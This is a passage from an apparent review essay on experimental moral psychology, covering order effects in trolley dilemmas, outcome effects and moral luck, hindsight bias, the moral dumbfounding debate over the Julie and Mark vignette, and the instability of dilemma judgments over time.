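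The causal explanation makes this objection more plausible. If reading Push leads people to notice that turning the trolley also kills someone, they have noticed something true and morally important. But the description of Switch already mentions the man on the side track, so people who read Push first learn no new fact about Switch, though they may give a known fact more weight.

*A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015) provides a clearer example of learning from a case. Participants considered a dilemma in which an overwhelming majority judged it inappropriate to maximise utility. This judgment contradicted a utilitarian principle they otherwise endorsed, and they revised the principle, as someone seeking reflective equilibrium might.

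Schwitzgebel accepts that when participants are new to the cases and answer after each one, most studies do not rule out learning. But he and Cushman also found order effects in professional philosophers, who are unlikely to learn much about trolley cases from another short questionnaire. They also asked the philosophers about the doctrine of double effect after both cases, and the order of the cases influenced the answers, which is a genuine ordering effect even by Horne and Livengood's definition.

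Schwitzgebel replies that the worry about general scepticism depends on how large and how common order effects are, not on whether they exist. Horne and Livengood also doubt that reading two dilemmas has any lasting impact on philosophers' beliefs, and infer that the effect is unlikely to matter outside the laboratory. Schwitzgebel agrees that the effect probably does not last, but he thinks this is the problem, because an opinion is unstable if it changes from one month to the next depending on what the person happened to read just before.

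His reply is convincing about philosophers, but it doesn't show how much of the effect in lay people comes from learning. A direct test would have one group read Switch then Push and another read Push then Switch, and ask both for a verdict on Switch only at the end. Both groups would have the same information, so if learning explains the effect, the difference between them should disappear. In Wiegmann and Okan's experiment, people read Push without judging it, but nobody read Push after Switch and then judged Switch, so the experiment provides only half of this comparison.

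Researchers could also let people revise their answers. If people learn something from Push that really bears on Switch, those who approved of turning the trolley and then read Push should want to go back and lower their rating. In Wiegmann and colleagues' experiment, the computer prevented changes to earlier answers. If the lesson is real, people who judged Switch harshly after Push should also still do so a week later when they see Switch on its own, whereas an effect of order alone should have worn off by then.

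## Judging conduct by how it turned out

Frank and Su both drive to work well rested, alert and within the speed limit. A child runs into the road and Frank's car kills her, while Su reaches the office without incident. Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, use a pair like this to introduce the outcome effect, in which people judge the same conduct more harshly when it happens to end badly. Experimenters usually show each participant only one of the two cases, and those who see the bad outcome tend to blame the agent more.

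Unlike a change of wording or order, a different outcome is a real difference between the cases, though not in anything that Frank or Su did, knew or could control. Psychologists often call the effect outcome bias, but this name assumes that it is an error.

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) defines hindsight bias as the belief that an event is more predictable once people know about it than it was before. The bias concerns probability rather than blame, so someone can show it about an election result without blaming anybody for that result.

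Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made the problem of moral luck famous. People seem to be morally responsible only for what they control. Yet a drunk driver who kills a child seems more blameworthy than an equally drunk driver who gets home safely, even though only chance separates the two. Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck*, call the first idea the Control Principle and the second the Difference Intuition. The two ideas conflict, so at least one must be false. Experiments can show whether people hold both, but not which one is true.

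The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the first experiments on hindsight bias in 1975. His participants read about obscure historical events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated how likely each of several outcomes had been. When he told them a particular outcome had occurred, they gave it a higher probability. They did so even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know the outcome, or as other people who did not know it would. He called this "creeping determinism".

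In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey reported a similar effect on judgments of decisions. In one case, a surgeon decides to perform a risky heart operation, and the patient either recovers or dies. Participants rated the thinking behind the decision as worse when the patient died, even though they understood that they had all the relevant information the surgeon had. Those Baron and Hershey asked also said that outcomes should not count. These ratings are not quite moral judgments, because a poor decision is not necessarily blameworthy.

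### How a bad outcome leads to blame

In Kneer and Machery's main scenario, a mother is about to bath her two-year-old son when the phone rings. She tells him to stand by the tub and leaves the room for five minutes. In one version the mother, Anna, returns to find her son drowned, and in the other the mother, Beth, finds him standing where she left him. Among 196 participants, those who read about Anna judged the mother's conduct more wrong (*d* = 0.44) and thought her more blameworthy (*d* = 0.39) than those who read about Beth did.

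The boy's death might cause this difference by directly making people harsher, by making them think Anna knew what would happen, or by making the accident seem more likely, so that she should have seen it coming. Kneer and Machery tested these possibilities with another 566 people. Participants' ratings of what Anna knew and believed hardly differed between the two versions. But they put the probability of an accident at 59% on average when the boy died and 47% when he did not. They also agreed more strongly when he died that Anna should have believed an accident was very likely (5.72 against 5.18 on a seven-point scale).

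This last question measures negligence. Under the US Model Penal Code, people are negligent if they should have been aware of a substantial risk, and reckless if they were aware of it and took it anyway. Kneer and Machery found that the difference in perceived probability accounted for the difference in negligence ratings, which accounted for part of the difference in wrongness ratings. They found the same pattern in a story about a toymaker who buys paint from a supplier with a history of lead contamination and does not test it. Once they took probability and negligence into account, whether children died had no further significant effect on ratings of wrongness or blame.

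Kneer and Skoczeń followed this up with ten preregistered experiments on 2,043 people. In their main scenario, a farmer, Ms. Russel, houses her fruit pickers beside a river that flooded two years earlier. This year she spends the money for flood protection on new kitchens. In one version the river stays low, and in the other an unexpected downpour floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children.

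Among the 169 people who each read one version, the flood had a substantial effect on blame (*d* = 0.70). Kneer and Skoczeń asked separately how likely a flood was "from an objective point of view" and whether Ms. Russel had good reasons to expect none. The answers to the second question mattered for blame. People who read about the flood thought she had weaker reasons for her optimism, so they considered her more negligent and blamed her more. Once these judgments were accounted for, the flood had no significant direct effect on blame. The pattern was much the same in a second scenario, about a man who speeds through an intersection while testing a repaired car.

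This kind of analysis cannot establish whether people judge negligence or blame first. The psychologist Mark Alicke and his colleagues argue that people blame the agent because of the harm and then rate him as negligent to justify the blame, which would produce similar correlations. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023), in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, reply that when they made an agent's conduct more careless, participants judged him more harshly. This shows that carelessness affects blame, but not that the outcome affects blame by making the agent seem careless. To test that, researchers have to hold the perceived risk constant and see whether the outcome effect shrinks, as one of Kneer and Skoczeń's later experiments does.

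### Why punishment is different

When Kneer and Skoczeń asked how much punishment Ms. Russel deserved, the flood had a much larger effect (*d* = 1.18). Perceived probability and negligence explained only about a third of that effect, and about a quarter in the intersection scenario, so people seem to punish partly for the harm itself.

Nobes and colleagues found that this direct effect depends on what the bad outcome is compared with. In a story they took from earlier research, Peter Garmess hears noises upstairs when his family is away. He takes a weapon, sees a shadow move and kills the person in his daughter's bedroom. Depending on the version, the dead man turns out to be a burglar or the daughter's boyfriend.

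In the first experiment, 300 mostly British participants gave Garmess two more points of punishment, on a scale from 0 to 10, for killing the boyfriend. Perceived negligence accounted for about 1.7 of those points, and the direct effect of the outcome was too small to distinguish from zero. Somebody had died in both versions, but in a second experiment, with 241 people, the burglar escaped unharmed. More than half of the effect of the outcome's severity on punishment was now direct, while its direct effect on blame was small and significant in only one of two analyses.

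Most participants in the second experiment punished Garmess severely only if they thought him negligent and the boyfriend had died. If the burglar got away, they gave Garmess little or no punishment, even if they thought him negligent. So luck mainly benefits careless people who happen to do no harm.

The second experiment also included a version in which Garmess is unarmed and only calls out, startling the intruder, who falls down the stairs. In that version, whether the boyfriend died or the burglar ran off made no significant difference to punishment, blame or wrongness. This suggests that people who really accept that Frank drove carefully may not hold the child's death against him. But the evidence is mixed, because in an earlier study of the same story, Mazzocco, Alicke and Davis found that people blamed even an unarmed Garmess slightly more when the victim was innocent.

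Nobes and colleagues suggest that punishment depends on outcomes because punishing people for harm discourages them from causing it again. They add that those who punish are unlikely to reason this way, since their usual motive is retribution.

### Moral luck when people see both cases

Kneer and Machery also had 95 people read about both mothers and rate each one. The table compares the results with those from the people who read about only one.

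| Judgment | Effect (*d*) when people saw one mother | Effect (*d*) when people saw both | Share who rated both mothers the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Permissibility | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

The effects on permissibility were not statistically significant in either design. The two columns of effect sizes appear comparable, because the reported test statistics imply that Kneer and Machery divided by the spread of the ratings in both designs, not by the spread of the changes in each participant's ratings.

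Kneer and Machery conclude that the puzzle of moral luck does not arise, because most people do not have the Difference Intuition about blame. In other experiments, more than 80% of participants agreed outright that two agents like Anna and Beth were equally blameworthy. This makes it less likely that participants who rated Anna and then immediately rated Beth on the same scale only wanted to look consistent. When Kneer and Machery described moral luck in the abstract, without a story, about three quarters of people still said that the two agents should be judged alike for wrongness, blame and permissibility.

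In Kneer and Skoczeń's flood scenario, more than 60% of participants blamed the two farmers equally, but the average difference in blame was still moderate (*d* = 0.49). In the intersection scenario, 86% blamed the two drivers equally.

The conclusion is weaker for punishment. Only 55% of people who compared two toymakers gave them the same punishment, and only about half did so for the two farmers and the two drivers. Kneer and Skoczeń reply that punishment has practical purposes, such as deterrence, so this pattern poses no puzzle about moral responsibility. But they asked participants how much punishment each agent *deserved*, so if participants meant what they said, many of them think that luck affects what someone deserves.

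A philosopher who has the Difference Intuition still has to explain or abandon it, even if few people share it. Kneer and Machery's results remove one reason for trusting the intuition, the belief that everyone shares it. Their results concern only luck in how an action turns out, and Nagel also discussed other kinds of moral luck.

### Three ways to reduce the effect

Jurors and managers rarely see a harmful case next to an otherwise identical harmless one. Kneer and Skoczeń therefore tested whether three methods could reduce the influence of outcomes when people judge a single case.

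In one method, participants estimated the risk before they learned the outcome, in the hope that they would stick to that estimate afterwards. In another, participants read two possible endings, one harmless and one harmful, before learning which had occurred. In the third, participants read that the case had gone to court and that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood that year at 5%. The table shows the size of the outcome effect under each method, as Cohen's *d*.

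| What participants received | Flood: blame | Flood: punishment | Intersection: blame | Intersection: punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the actual outcome | 0.70 | 1.18 | 0.52 | 1.45 |
| A request to estimate the risk beforehand | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Both possible endings | 0.48 | 0.44 | Not significant | 0.91 |
| An expert's estimate of the risk | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 1.12 |

Estimating the risk beforehand worked poorly. When Kneer and Skoczeń combined data from the two scenarios, this method significantly reduced the outcome effect on punishment and on the agent's reasons for optimism, but not on blame or negligence. Reading both endings reduced the effect on every measure except recklessness, and seeing the expert's estimate reduced it on every measure. In the flood scenario, each of the last two methods made the difference in perceived negligence too small to detect.

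Kneer and Skoczeń think the expert's estimate worked best, and it did bring the two groups' probability judgments closest together. For punishment, though, reading both endings worked at least as well. They also warn that an expert with this much influence over a verdict needs to be chosen carefully.

The expert's estimate also helps test whether a bad outcome increases blame only by making the harm seem likelier. If so, fixing the probability should remove the effect on blame. The estimate cut the effect nearly in half in the flood scenario and by roughly a quarter in the intersection scenario, but the remaining effect was statistically significant in both. So perceived probability contributes to blame but probably isn't the whole explanation. It is hard to be sure, because more than half of the participants in the flood scenario still gave a probability above the expert's 5%.

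### Lawyers and insolvency specialists

Courts often have to decide in hindsight whether somebody took an unreasonable risk. In *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors' liability*, Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,729 insolvency lawyers, accountants, trustees, judges and related professionals for two experiments, and analysed the answers of the 1,469 who spent long enough reading the case. More than 80% of the recruits said they investigated or decided on liability as part of their work.

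The case described a struggling company whose new chief executive proposed a risky rescue plan. In the first experiment, half the participants also learned that the company went bankrupt, and that employees lost their jobs and small shareholders lost their savings. Strohmaier and colleagues told this group to ignore the bankruptcy when estimating how likely it had been.

Participants who knew about the bankruptcy rated the plan 1.4 points worse on an 11-point scale (*d* ≈ 0.66) and held the chief executive more responsible, by 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. But their estimates of the probability of bankruptcy were only slightly higher, at 52% compared with 48%. This difference seems too small to explain their much lower opinion of the plan, which again suggests that hindsight about probability is only part of the explanation.

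The second experiment added a group who learned that the plan had saved the company. On a seven-point scale where higher numbers are worse, participants rated the plan 2.5 if they learned that the company survived, 3.6 if they did not know the outcome and 4.5 if they learned that the company went bankrupt. Knowing about the bankruptcy also raised estimates of its probability from 34% to 42%. This was a larger increase than in the first experiment, perhaps because Strohmaier and colleagues now asked participants to divide 100% between three possible endings.

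This time, however, knowing about the bankruptcy made no difference to judgments of legal responsibility. Before answering this question, the participants who had not been given an outcome read the full description of the bankruptcy and imagined that it had happened, so both groups were judging the same event, whether real or hypothetical. Strohmaier and colleagues had also dropped a question about negligence from their measure of responsibility, which may have contributed to the different result.

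In both experiments, the bankruptcy lowered opinions of the plan almost twice as much among people with a strong belief in free will as among people with a weak one. Belief in free will made no such difference when the plan succeeded. People who believe strongly in free will tend to favour harsher punishment, so Strohmaier and colleagues take the difference as a sign that a wish to blame someone drives part of the effect. Their interpretation fits Alicke's view, but the evidence is indirect because they did not measure the wish to blame.

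### When the outcome is evidence

A bad outcome can be a good reason to think worse of someone. Wittlin, in *Hindsight Evidence*, points out that courts and scholars have concentrated on keeping outcomes away from jurors, although bad outcomes can indicate bad decisions. Suppose that 20% of agents are careless, that carelessness leads to harm 10% of the time, and that careful conduct leads to harm 2% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an agent who caused harm was careless is

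(0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.02) = 0.020 / 0.036 ≈ 56%

A person who reasons perfectly can show a large outcome effect. Suppose that out of 1,000 agents, 200 are careless and cause 20 accidents, while 800 are careful and cause 16. Someone who knows only that there was an accident should raise the probability of carelessness from 20% to about 56%. A safe outcome is much weaker evidence and lowers it only to about 19%, because most careless agents cause no accident.

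This justification no longer applies if the judge knows how the agent behaved and how large the risk was. The accidents give no reason to think that the 16 careful agents who caused harm were careless. One accident also does not show that a known risk of 2% was really higher, since a 2% risk leads to harm one time in fifty. Blaming these agents more than other careful agents can be justified only if the harm itself matters to blame, which the Control Principle denies.

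Most experiments fall somewhere between these extremes. Kneer and Machery describe exactly what both mothers did, but not how likely a two-year-old is to climb into a bath within five minutes. The outcome is some evidence of that risk. In a standard model of learning about an unknown risk, if someone's prior opinion is worth as much as *n* observed cases, seeing harm instead of no harm raises their estimate by 1/(*n* + 1). The model produces the gap of 11 percentage points between the two groups when *n* is about 8, which is not obviously unreasonable for people who have never thought about the question.

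Nobes and colleagues make a similar point about Garmess. Like him, most readers probably assume that the noise upstairs is a burglar. If the dead man turns out to be the daughter's boyfriend, readers learn that this assumption was unsafe and may reasonably decide that Garmess should have called out first. If he is a burglar, they may never consider that he could have been anyone else.

Negligence depends on what the agent should have believed at the time, without knowing the outcome. Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* that the outcome can still be informative about what the agent should have believed. He considers a juror who has to decide how strongly a railway company's evidence pointed to a derailment. The juror has read a summary of the evidence, but the company's employees knew far more than a summary can contain. Since evidence is more often accurate than misleading, the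 derailment suggests that the company's full evidence pointed to one more strongly than the juror would otherwise have thought.

Hedden also argues that hindsight can help a juror who has all the company's evidence but is unsure what it supports. He imagines someone analysing data on a chemical and a rare cancer who can't remember which of two versions of a formula is correct. One version puts an exposed person's chance of cancer at 0.999 and the other at 0.001. If an exposed person then gets the cancer, the first version is very probably correct, so the analyst should conclude that the data had strongly supported this outcome.

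In Hedden's notation, ES<sub>A</sub>(*H*) is the degree to which agent A's evidence supports a hypothesis *H*, and a person shows hindsight bias if, for some threshold *t*,

P(ES<sub>A</sub>(*H*) > *t* | *H*) > P(ES<sub>A</sub>(*H*) > *t*)

Learning that a hypothesis is true makes people more confident that another person's evidence strongly supported it. Hedden claims that this is often rational, but not when people raise their confidence too far or do so because they want the world to seem orderly. If he is right, methods that remove hindsight from a trial could sometimes make verdicts less accurate.

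The forum post *only fools avoid hindsight bias* applies similar reasoning to a person's memory of their own predictions. Suppose you can't remember whether you gave an event a probability of 40% or 80%, and each seems equally likely, so your best estimate is 60%. If your predictions are usually accurate, events you rate at 80% happen twice as often as events you rate at 40%. Once the event occurs, your best estimate of what you said should rise to about 67%. A reader objected that a later event cannot change the earlier probability, which is true, but the event can still be evidence about what that probability was.

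Hedden presents his argument as correcting a near-universal view, but psychologists have often recognised these possibilities and designed experiments around them. Baron and Hershey's participants understood that they had all the relevant information the surgeon had, so the patient's death could not be evidence that the surgeon knew something they didn't. Kneer and Machery discuss whether people reasonably treat the outcome as evidence, and Kneer and Skoczeń test whether the effect is a bias.

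Kneer and Skoczeń's test is less decisive than they suggest. They argue that if most people assign the same probability when they see both outcomes, then the difference between people who see only one must be a mistake. But seeing both outcomes also gives people information. Someone who knows that two farms took the same precautions and only one flooded has the same evidence about both, and should assign them the same risk. Someone who had read only about the flood could still reasonably assign a higher risk. Nobes and colleagues make this point about the experiments in which participants read both endings.

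The expert's estimate provides a better test because it gives participants a figure for the risk. If they believed the expert, the flood gave them no reason to assign a probability above 5%, yet more than half of them did. Participants also blamed Ms. Russel more when the flood came, although the two groups no longer differed significantly in how likely they thought the flood had been or how negligent they thought she was. Most people who compared the two farmers blamed them equally, so the extra blame is a mistake by the standard that most participants applied when they saw both cases, though someone who believes that causing harm makes a person more blameworthy could accept it as correct.

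## Holding a moral judgment without being able to defend it

Changes in wording, order or outcome can alter people's verdicts on the same conduct. In moral dumbfounding, by contrast, people keep their verdict even though they cannot defend it. They admit that they have no reason for it, or say only that the act is "just wrong".

The best-known example is a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister travelling in France during a college vacation. One night, alone in a cabin near the beach, they decide it would be fun to have sex. Julie is already taking birth control pills, and Mark also uses a condom. They both enjoy it but decide not to do it again. They keep the night a secret, which makes them feel closer.

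### The interviews

Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, gave this story to about 30 undergraduates at the University of Virginia. They wrote it so that nobody is harmed, because people in Western countries usually justify moral condemnation by pointing to harm. An interviewer asked each student whether the act was wrong and why, then argued against the answer. Students who worried about inbreeding had overlooked that the siblings used two forms of contraception. When students said that the siblings would suffer emotionally, the interviewer replied that no harm was done, and that an act is not wrong just because it is disgusting.

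At first, 20% of the students said it was OK for Julie and Mark to have sex. By the end, 32% did, an increase of only about four people. Some of the 68% who still condemned the act may have had reasons they had not abandoned, so that figure cannot be taken as the rate of dumbfounding.

The students also discussed a woman who cooks and eats part of a corpse from the laboratory where she works, and the Heinz dilemma, in which a man could steal a drug to save his dying wife. In two further tasks, the interviewer invited them to drink juice after he had dipped a sterilised cockroach in it, and to sell him their soul for two dollars in a contract marked as not binding. Students said things like "it's just wrong" significantly more often about incest than about Heinz. They were also more likely to admit that they could not explain themselves when discussing incest, cannibalism or the sale of their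 soul than when discussing Heinz. Butterfill emphasises this comparison in his lecture notes, also titled *Moral Dumbfounding*. Anyone can run out of reasons if an interviewer keeps arguing, so the Heinz dilemma provides a baseline.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt used these interviews to support an intuition-first model of moral judgment. *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) argues that people who hear about Julie and Mark feel a flash of revulsion and immediately know that the act is wrong. They are not aware of reasoning their way to this verdict, and they usually start reasoning afterwards, to justify it. If their reasons had produced the verdict, they should drop it once the interviewer rebuts those reasons. Haidt told Sommers (2005) that knowing that something is wrong and explaining why are "completely separate processes". Some of the students were flustered when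 they ran out of reasons, but others were "comfortably dumbfounded" and calmly repeated that the act was just wrong.

A study of about 30 students is limited evidence for this conclusion, especially since it was never peer-reviewed. The study also concerns an unusual kind of case. Students made the fewest unsupported declarations about the Heinz dilemma, so even these interviews do not suggest that people are equally unable to defend all their moral judgments.

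*Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017) was the first direct attempt to replicate the effect. In two of its computer-based studies, 20% and 16% of people admitted to having no reason for their verdict. The figures rose to 32% and 24% when people who offered only an unsupported declaration were included. The 20% and 16% are far below 68%, but they are a better measure because they count only people who said they had no reason, rather than everyone who kept their verdict.

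### Whether people really had no reasons

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the interviewer had only stopped people from mentioning their reasons. A reader may not believe that siblings could have sex without damaging their relationship, whatever the story says. Royzman and colleagues first asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The students readily believed that Julie and Mark would keep their secret (83), but not that the relationship would be unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or people close to them (20). Nobody had asked these students whether the act was wrong, so they were not defending a stated verdict.

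Royzman and colleagues then interviewed 28 other students, of whom 21 condemned the act. The interviewer gave 19 of the 21 a standard rebuttal, which ended with the claim that no harm had occurred or would occur. None of them changed their verdict, but their average number of reasons fell from about two to 0.3. At some point in the interview, 15 of the 21 chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt that the act was wrong.

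These students met the original standards for being dumbfounded. Yet all 21 said they could not believe the sex would have no bad consequences. The interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, and all 17 agreed that they should not have dropped their reasons. Most said they had felt pressured or thought they had to answer as if no harm could follow.

The students also dropped reasons that the rebuttal did not address. An act that turned out to be harmless may still have been risky, and it can still break a moral rule. But seven of the ten students who had appealed to a rule against incest later said they had no strong reason for their judgment. Royzman and colleagues think these students took such reasons to be irrelevant once the interviewer had made harm the subject. A defender of Haidt could reply that people would not give up a reason so easily if their judgment depended on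 it.

In a third study, Royzman and colleagues gave 53 students several surveys, weeks apart. They counted a student as lacking a reason only if the student believed both that the act was harmless and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only when it harms someone. Fourteen students met both conditions, and four of them had condemned Julie and Mark. When an interviewer showed these four that their answers conflicted, one withdrew her verdict and another gave up the principle that harmless acts are not wrong. A third said he had only meant that society disapproves. The fourth kept both his verdict and his principle, and could not or would not reconcile them. Royzman and colleagues therefore put the rate of dumbfounding at 1 in 53, which they describe as not significantly different from zero.

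That test is irrelevant because one real case is enough to show that dumbfounding exists. The figure is also low partly because only 14 of the 53 students could have qualified. Comparing the students who had one of these reasons with those who did not is more informative. About 82% of the students with a reason condemned the act (32 of 39), compared with 29% of those without (4 of 14). This is strong evidence that verdicts and reasons are associated, but it does not show which comes first. People who already think that incest is wrong may find it harder to believe that it was harmless. Royzman and colleagues accept this possibility but reply that such a belief is still sincere, so a person who holds it has a reason. Their reply answers the claim that people have no reasons, but not Haidt's claim that the verdict comes before the reasons.

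### Condemning the risk

People can also condemn Julie and Mark while accepting that nothing bad happened. A drunk driver who gets home safely has done something wrong because he could have killed someone. Similarly, Julie and Mark did not know beforehand that the night would leave their relationship unharmed. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, argue that this risk of harm could explain much of the condemnation, and that replying "no harm was done" does not answer the objection. People who object to the risk are judging the act rather than its outcome, which is how most participants in the moral luck experiments thought people should judge.

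Stanley and colleagues changed the siblings in the story to first cousins, because nearly everyone condemns sibling incest, which leaves little variation to study. In their first experiment, 238 people rated how likely it was that the act could have had harmful consequences, then how wrong it was. The two ratings correlated at 0.64 for the cousin story and 0.42 for the cannibalism story.

Another 636 people read one of the two stories, followed by a list of three ways events could have gone differently. Some lists described possible harms, such as the contraception failing or the family finding out, while others described neutral changes, such as a trip to Switzerland instead of France. Reading about possible harms raised the average wrongness rating of the cousins' behaviour from 4.57 to 5.04 on a seven-point scale (*d* = 0.23), and that of cannibalism from 6.11 to 6.46 (*d* = 0.29).

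These results show that thinking about risk makes people somewhat harsher, but not that risk accounts for most of the condemnation. None of the experiments measured dumbfounding, because nobody asked participants to defend their verdicts.

Stanley and colleagues' data are also consistent with a large role for emotion. They asked about disgust for six stories, and in five of them disgust correlated more strongly with wrongness than perceived risk did. In the story about the cousins, the correlations were 0.80 for disgust and 0.61 for risk. The published figures imply that the correlation between risk and wrongness was only about 0.18 among people who felt equally disgusted, while the correlation between disgust and wrongness was still about 0.67 among people who saw the same risk.

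In Royzman and colleagues' third study, by contrast, doubts about the siblings' relationship predicted condemnation, and disgust did not add significantly to the prediction. The difference may come from how the researchers measured disgust. Royzman and colleagues asked about gagging, nausea and loss of appetite, while Stanley and colleagues asked people how disgusted they were, and many people use that word just to express moral disapproval. Part of the 0.80 correlation may therefore come from people reporting the same moral judgment in both answers.

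### Endorsing a reason and relying on it

In *Reasons or Rationalisations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues argue that people who condemn incest may agree with a reason that a researcher offers them even if it played no part in their judgment. Royzman and colleagues, whom they criticise, would then exclude these people as having a reason when they are really dumbfounded. In their example, John suggests going for a swim, and Pat refuses because getting changed and drying off is too much effort. John adds that a surfing competition will have made the place crowded anyway, and Pat says "exactly". Pat accepts that the crowd is a reason not to go, but he had already decided before John mentioned it.

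McHugh and colleagues proposed two further tests. People who rely on a reason should be able to name it without a prompt and apply it consistently to other cases. In three online studies, participants read about Julie and Mark, judged the act and explained their verdict in their own words. After a series of counter-arguments, they were asked how there could be anything wrong with behaviour that did not harm anyone. They could answer that there was nothing wrong with it, that it was wrong and they could give a valid reason, or that it was wrong but they could not think of a reason. McHugh and colleagues counted only the last answer as dumbfounding. They treated statements like "it's just wrong" as appeals to a norm, as Royzman and colleagues had argued they should.

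Participants also answered Royzman and colleagues' questions about harm and norms. In the second and third studies, they said whether boxing and contact sports are wrong, and rated two people who do something that could harm either of them. On this test, someone who condemns Julie and Mark because their behaviour could cause harm should also condemn these activities.

The table shows how many people said that the act was wrong but that they could not think of a reason. The first column of results includes everyone, and the others apply different rules for excluding people who had a reason.

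| Study | Everyone | Excluding people who endorsed a reason | Excluding them only if they also named it unprompted | Also requiring consistent use of the harm reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 of 110 (18%) | 0 of 14 | 8 of 52 (15%) | Not tested |
| Second | 21 of 111 (19%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 61 (15%) | 10 of 73 (14%) |
| Third | 88 of 502 (18%) | 9 of 84 (11%) | 52 of 294 (18%) | 69 of 345 (20%) |

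McHugh and colleagues conclude that dumbfounding is real but less common than the early reports suggested. By their strictest standard for having a reason, 69 of the 502 people in the largest study were dumbfounded, or about 14%. By Royzman and colleagues' standard, only nine were, or 1.8%, which is very close to the 1 in 53 that Royzman's group originally found. The two groups therefore got similar answers from their participants, and their estimates differ mainly because they disagree about what counts as having a reason.

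The main evidence for the new rules comes from people who said nothing was wrong with what Julie and Mark did. In each study, more than half of these people had endorsed one of the reasons for condemning it, so endorsing a reason is not enough to make someone condemn the act. But a reason can influence a judgment without deciding it, so the people who did condemn the act may still have been influenced by the reasons they endorsed.

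Verdicts and reasons also went together closely in the largest study. Of the 84 people who endorsed neither reason, 25 (30%) said the act was wrong, compared with 352 (84%) of the other 418. These percentages are close to the 29% and 82% in Royzman and colleagues' much smaller sample. But participants answered the questions about harm after giving their verdict, so some may have endorsed harm as a reason to justify that verdict.

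The consistency test is too demanding. It tests whether people apply the principle that any activity which might harm the participants is wrong, which hardly anyone believes. Only one of the 111 people in the second study passed. Someone can object to the risk that Julie and Mark took and still accept boxing, because boxers risk their own bodies under the rules of a sport, while the siblings risked a family relationship for one night's fun. McHugh and colleagues acknowledge that people may rely on narrower principles about harm.

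Requiring people to name a reason unprompted is more sensible, but someone can have a reason and fail to put it into words. The questionnaire may also have encouraged people to say they had no reason, because it told them that nobody had been harmed, as the interviewers had done, and made anyone who claimed a valid reason type it out. McHugh and colleagues recognise that some people may have given the dumbfounded answer out of laziness or inattention. The true rate is probably between their figure and Royzman and colleagues', but these studies are not enough to narrow it further.

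### Stable verdicts and unstable reasons

People rarely change their verdicts on Julie and Mark in response to argument. In McHugh and colleagues' largest study, only 42 of 502 people moved between calling the act wrong, neutral and right after reading the counter-arguments, and only seven of them moved between wrong and right. By contrast, reading about Push first can considerably lower approval of Switch, even though people who approve of Switch can point to the five lives saved as an obvious reason. So the stability of a verdict does not necessarily show whether people have a good reason for it.

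*Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* attributes the stability of judgments about taboos to how people learn them. People often hear that incest is wrong but rarely hear anyone discuss why, so they become certain of the verdict without learning the arguments for it. This could also explain why different cases dumbfound people in different places. Butterfill's notes report later research in which Push produced the most dumbfounding in samples from India and from the Middle East and North Africa, cannibalism in Chinese samples, and incest in Western ones.

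Haidt and Björklund also reported that distracting people with a second task made them more dumbfounded without changing their verdicts. This would fit the idea that people judge and justify by separate processes, but the report gives few details of the experiment. McHugh (2018), in *It's wrong but I can't explain why!*, tested explanations of dumbfounding in seven studies, four of which used a distracting task, and found only weak support for those explanations.

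Asking people for their reasons is an unreliable way to find out what moved them, whichever side is right about Julie and Mark. If Haidt is right, people often come up with their reasons after reaching a verdict. If Royzman and colleagues are right, people have real reasons but disown them under a little pressure from an interviewer. People can also be swayed by things they think should not count, as Baron and Hershey found with outcomes.

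Researchers can learn more by changing the supposed reason for a judgment and seeing whether the judgment changes, as Stanley and colleagues did when they drew attention to possible harms. This method works even when people cannot explain their judgments. However, it measures how much a reason influences a group and cannot identify what led a particular person to their judgment.

A judgment that someone cannot defend may still be a good one. Native speakers can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing the rule it breaks, and moral judgment may work similarly. Most people are sure that it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge, though philosophers still disagree about which principle explains why. Stanley and colleagues argue that people find incest difficult to think and talk about, and may never have considered why it is wrong, so failing to produce a reason on the spot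 does not show that they have none. The philosopher Daniel Jacobson argues that contraception is a distraction in the story of Julie and Mark, because the real danger is to their relationship as siblings. Someone who says that the act is "just wrong" may be responding to this danger without being able to describe it.

People also defend prejudices by claiming to have a reason that they cannot put into words. In research on sexual morality, Haidt and Matthew Hersh found that conservatives were more likely than liberals to become dumbfounded, and that the two groups differed most over homosexuality. Someone who finds homosexuality "just wrong" could claim to have such a reason. To tell a prejudice from a judgment based on a real reason, somebody has to state the reason and check whether it is true of the conduct in question. Jacobson has at least proposed a reason that people can examine in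 the case of Julie and Mark.

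## Giving different answers to the same case on different days

People often change their answers to sacrificial dilemmas when asked again a week later, even if nobody has argued with them in the meantime. By contrast, few people changed their verdict on Julie and Mark, even after reading several counter-arguments.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong had 288 people, nearly all from the UK, judge six dilemmas online and judge them again 6 to 8 days later. Each dilemma traded one life for five. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" in the middle. Each participant saw the cases in the same order both times, so a change of order cannot explain a change of answer. The researchers changed only the agents' names, to make people less likely to recognise the cases and repeat their answers.

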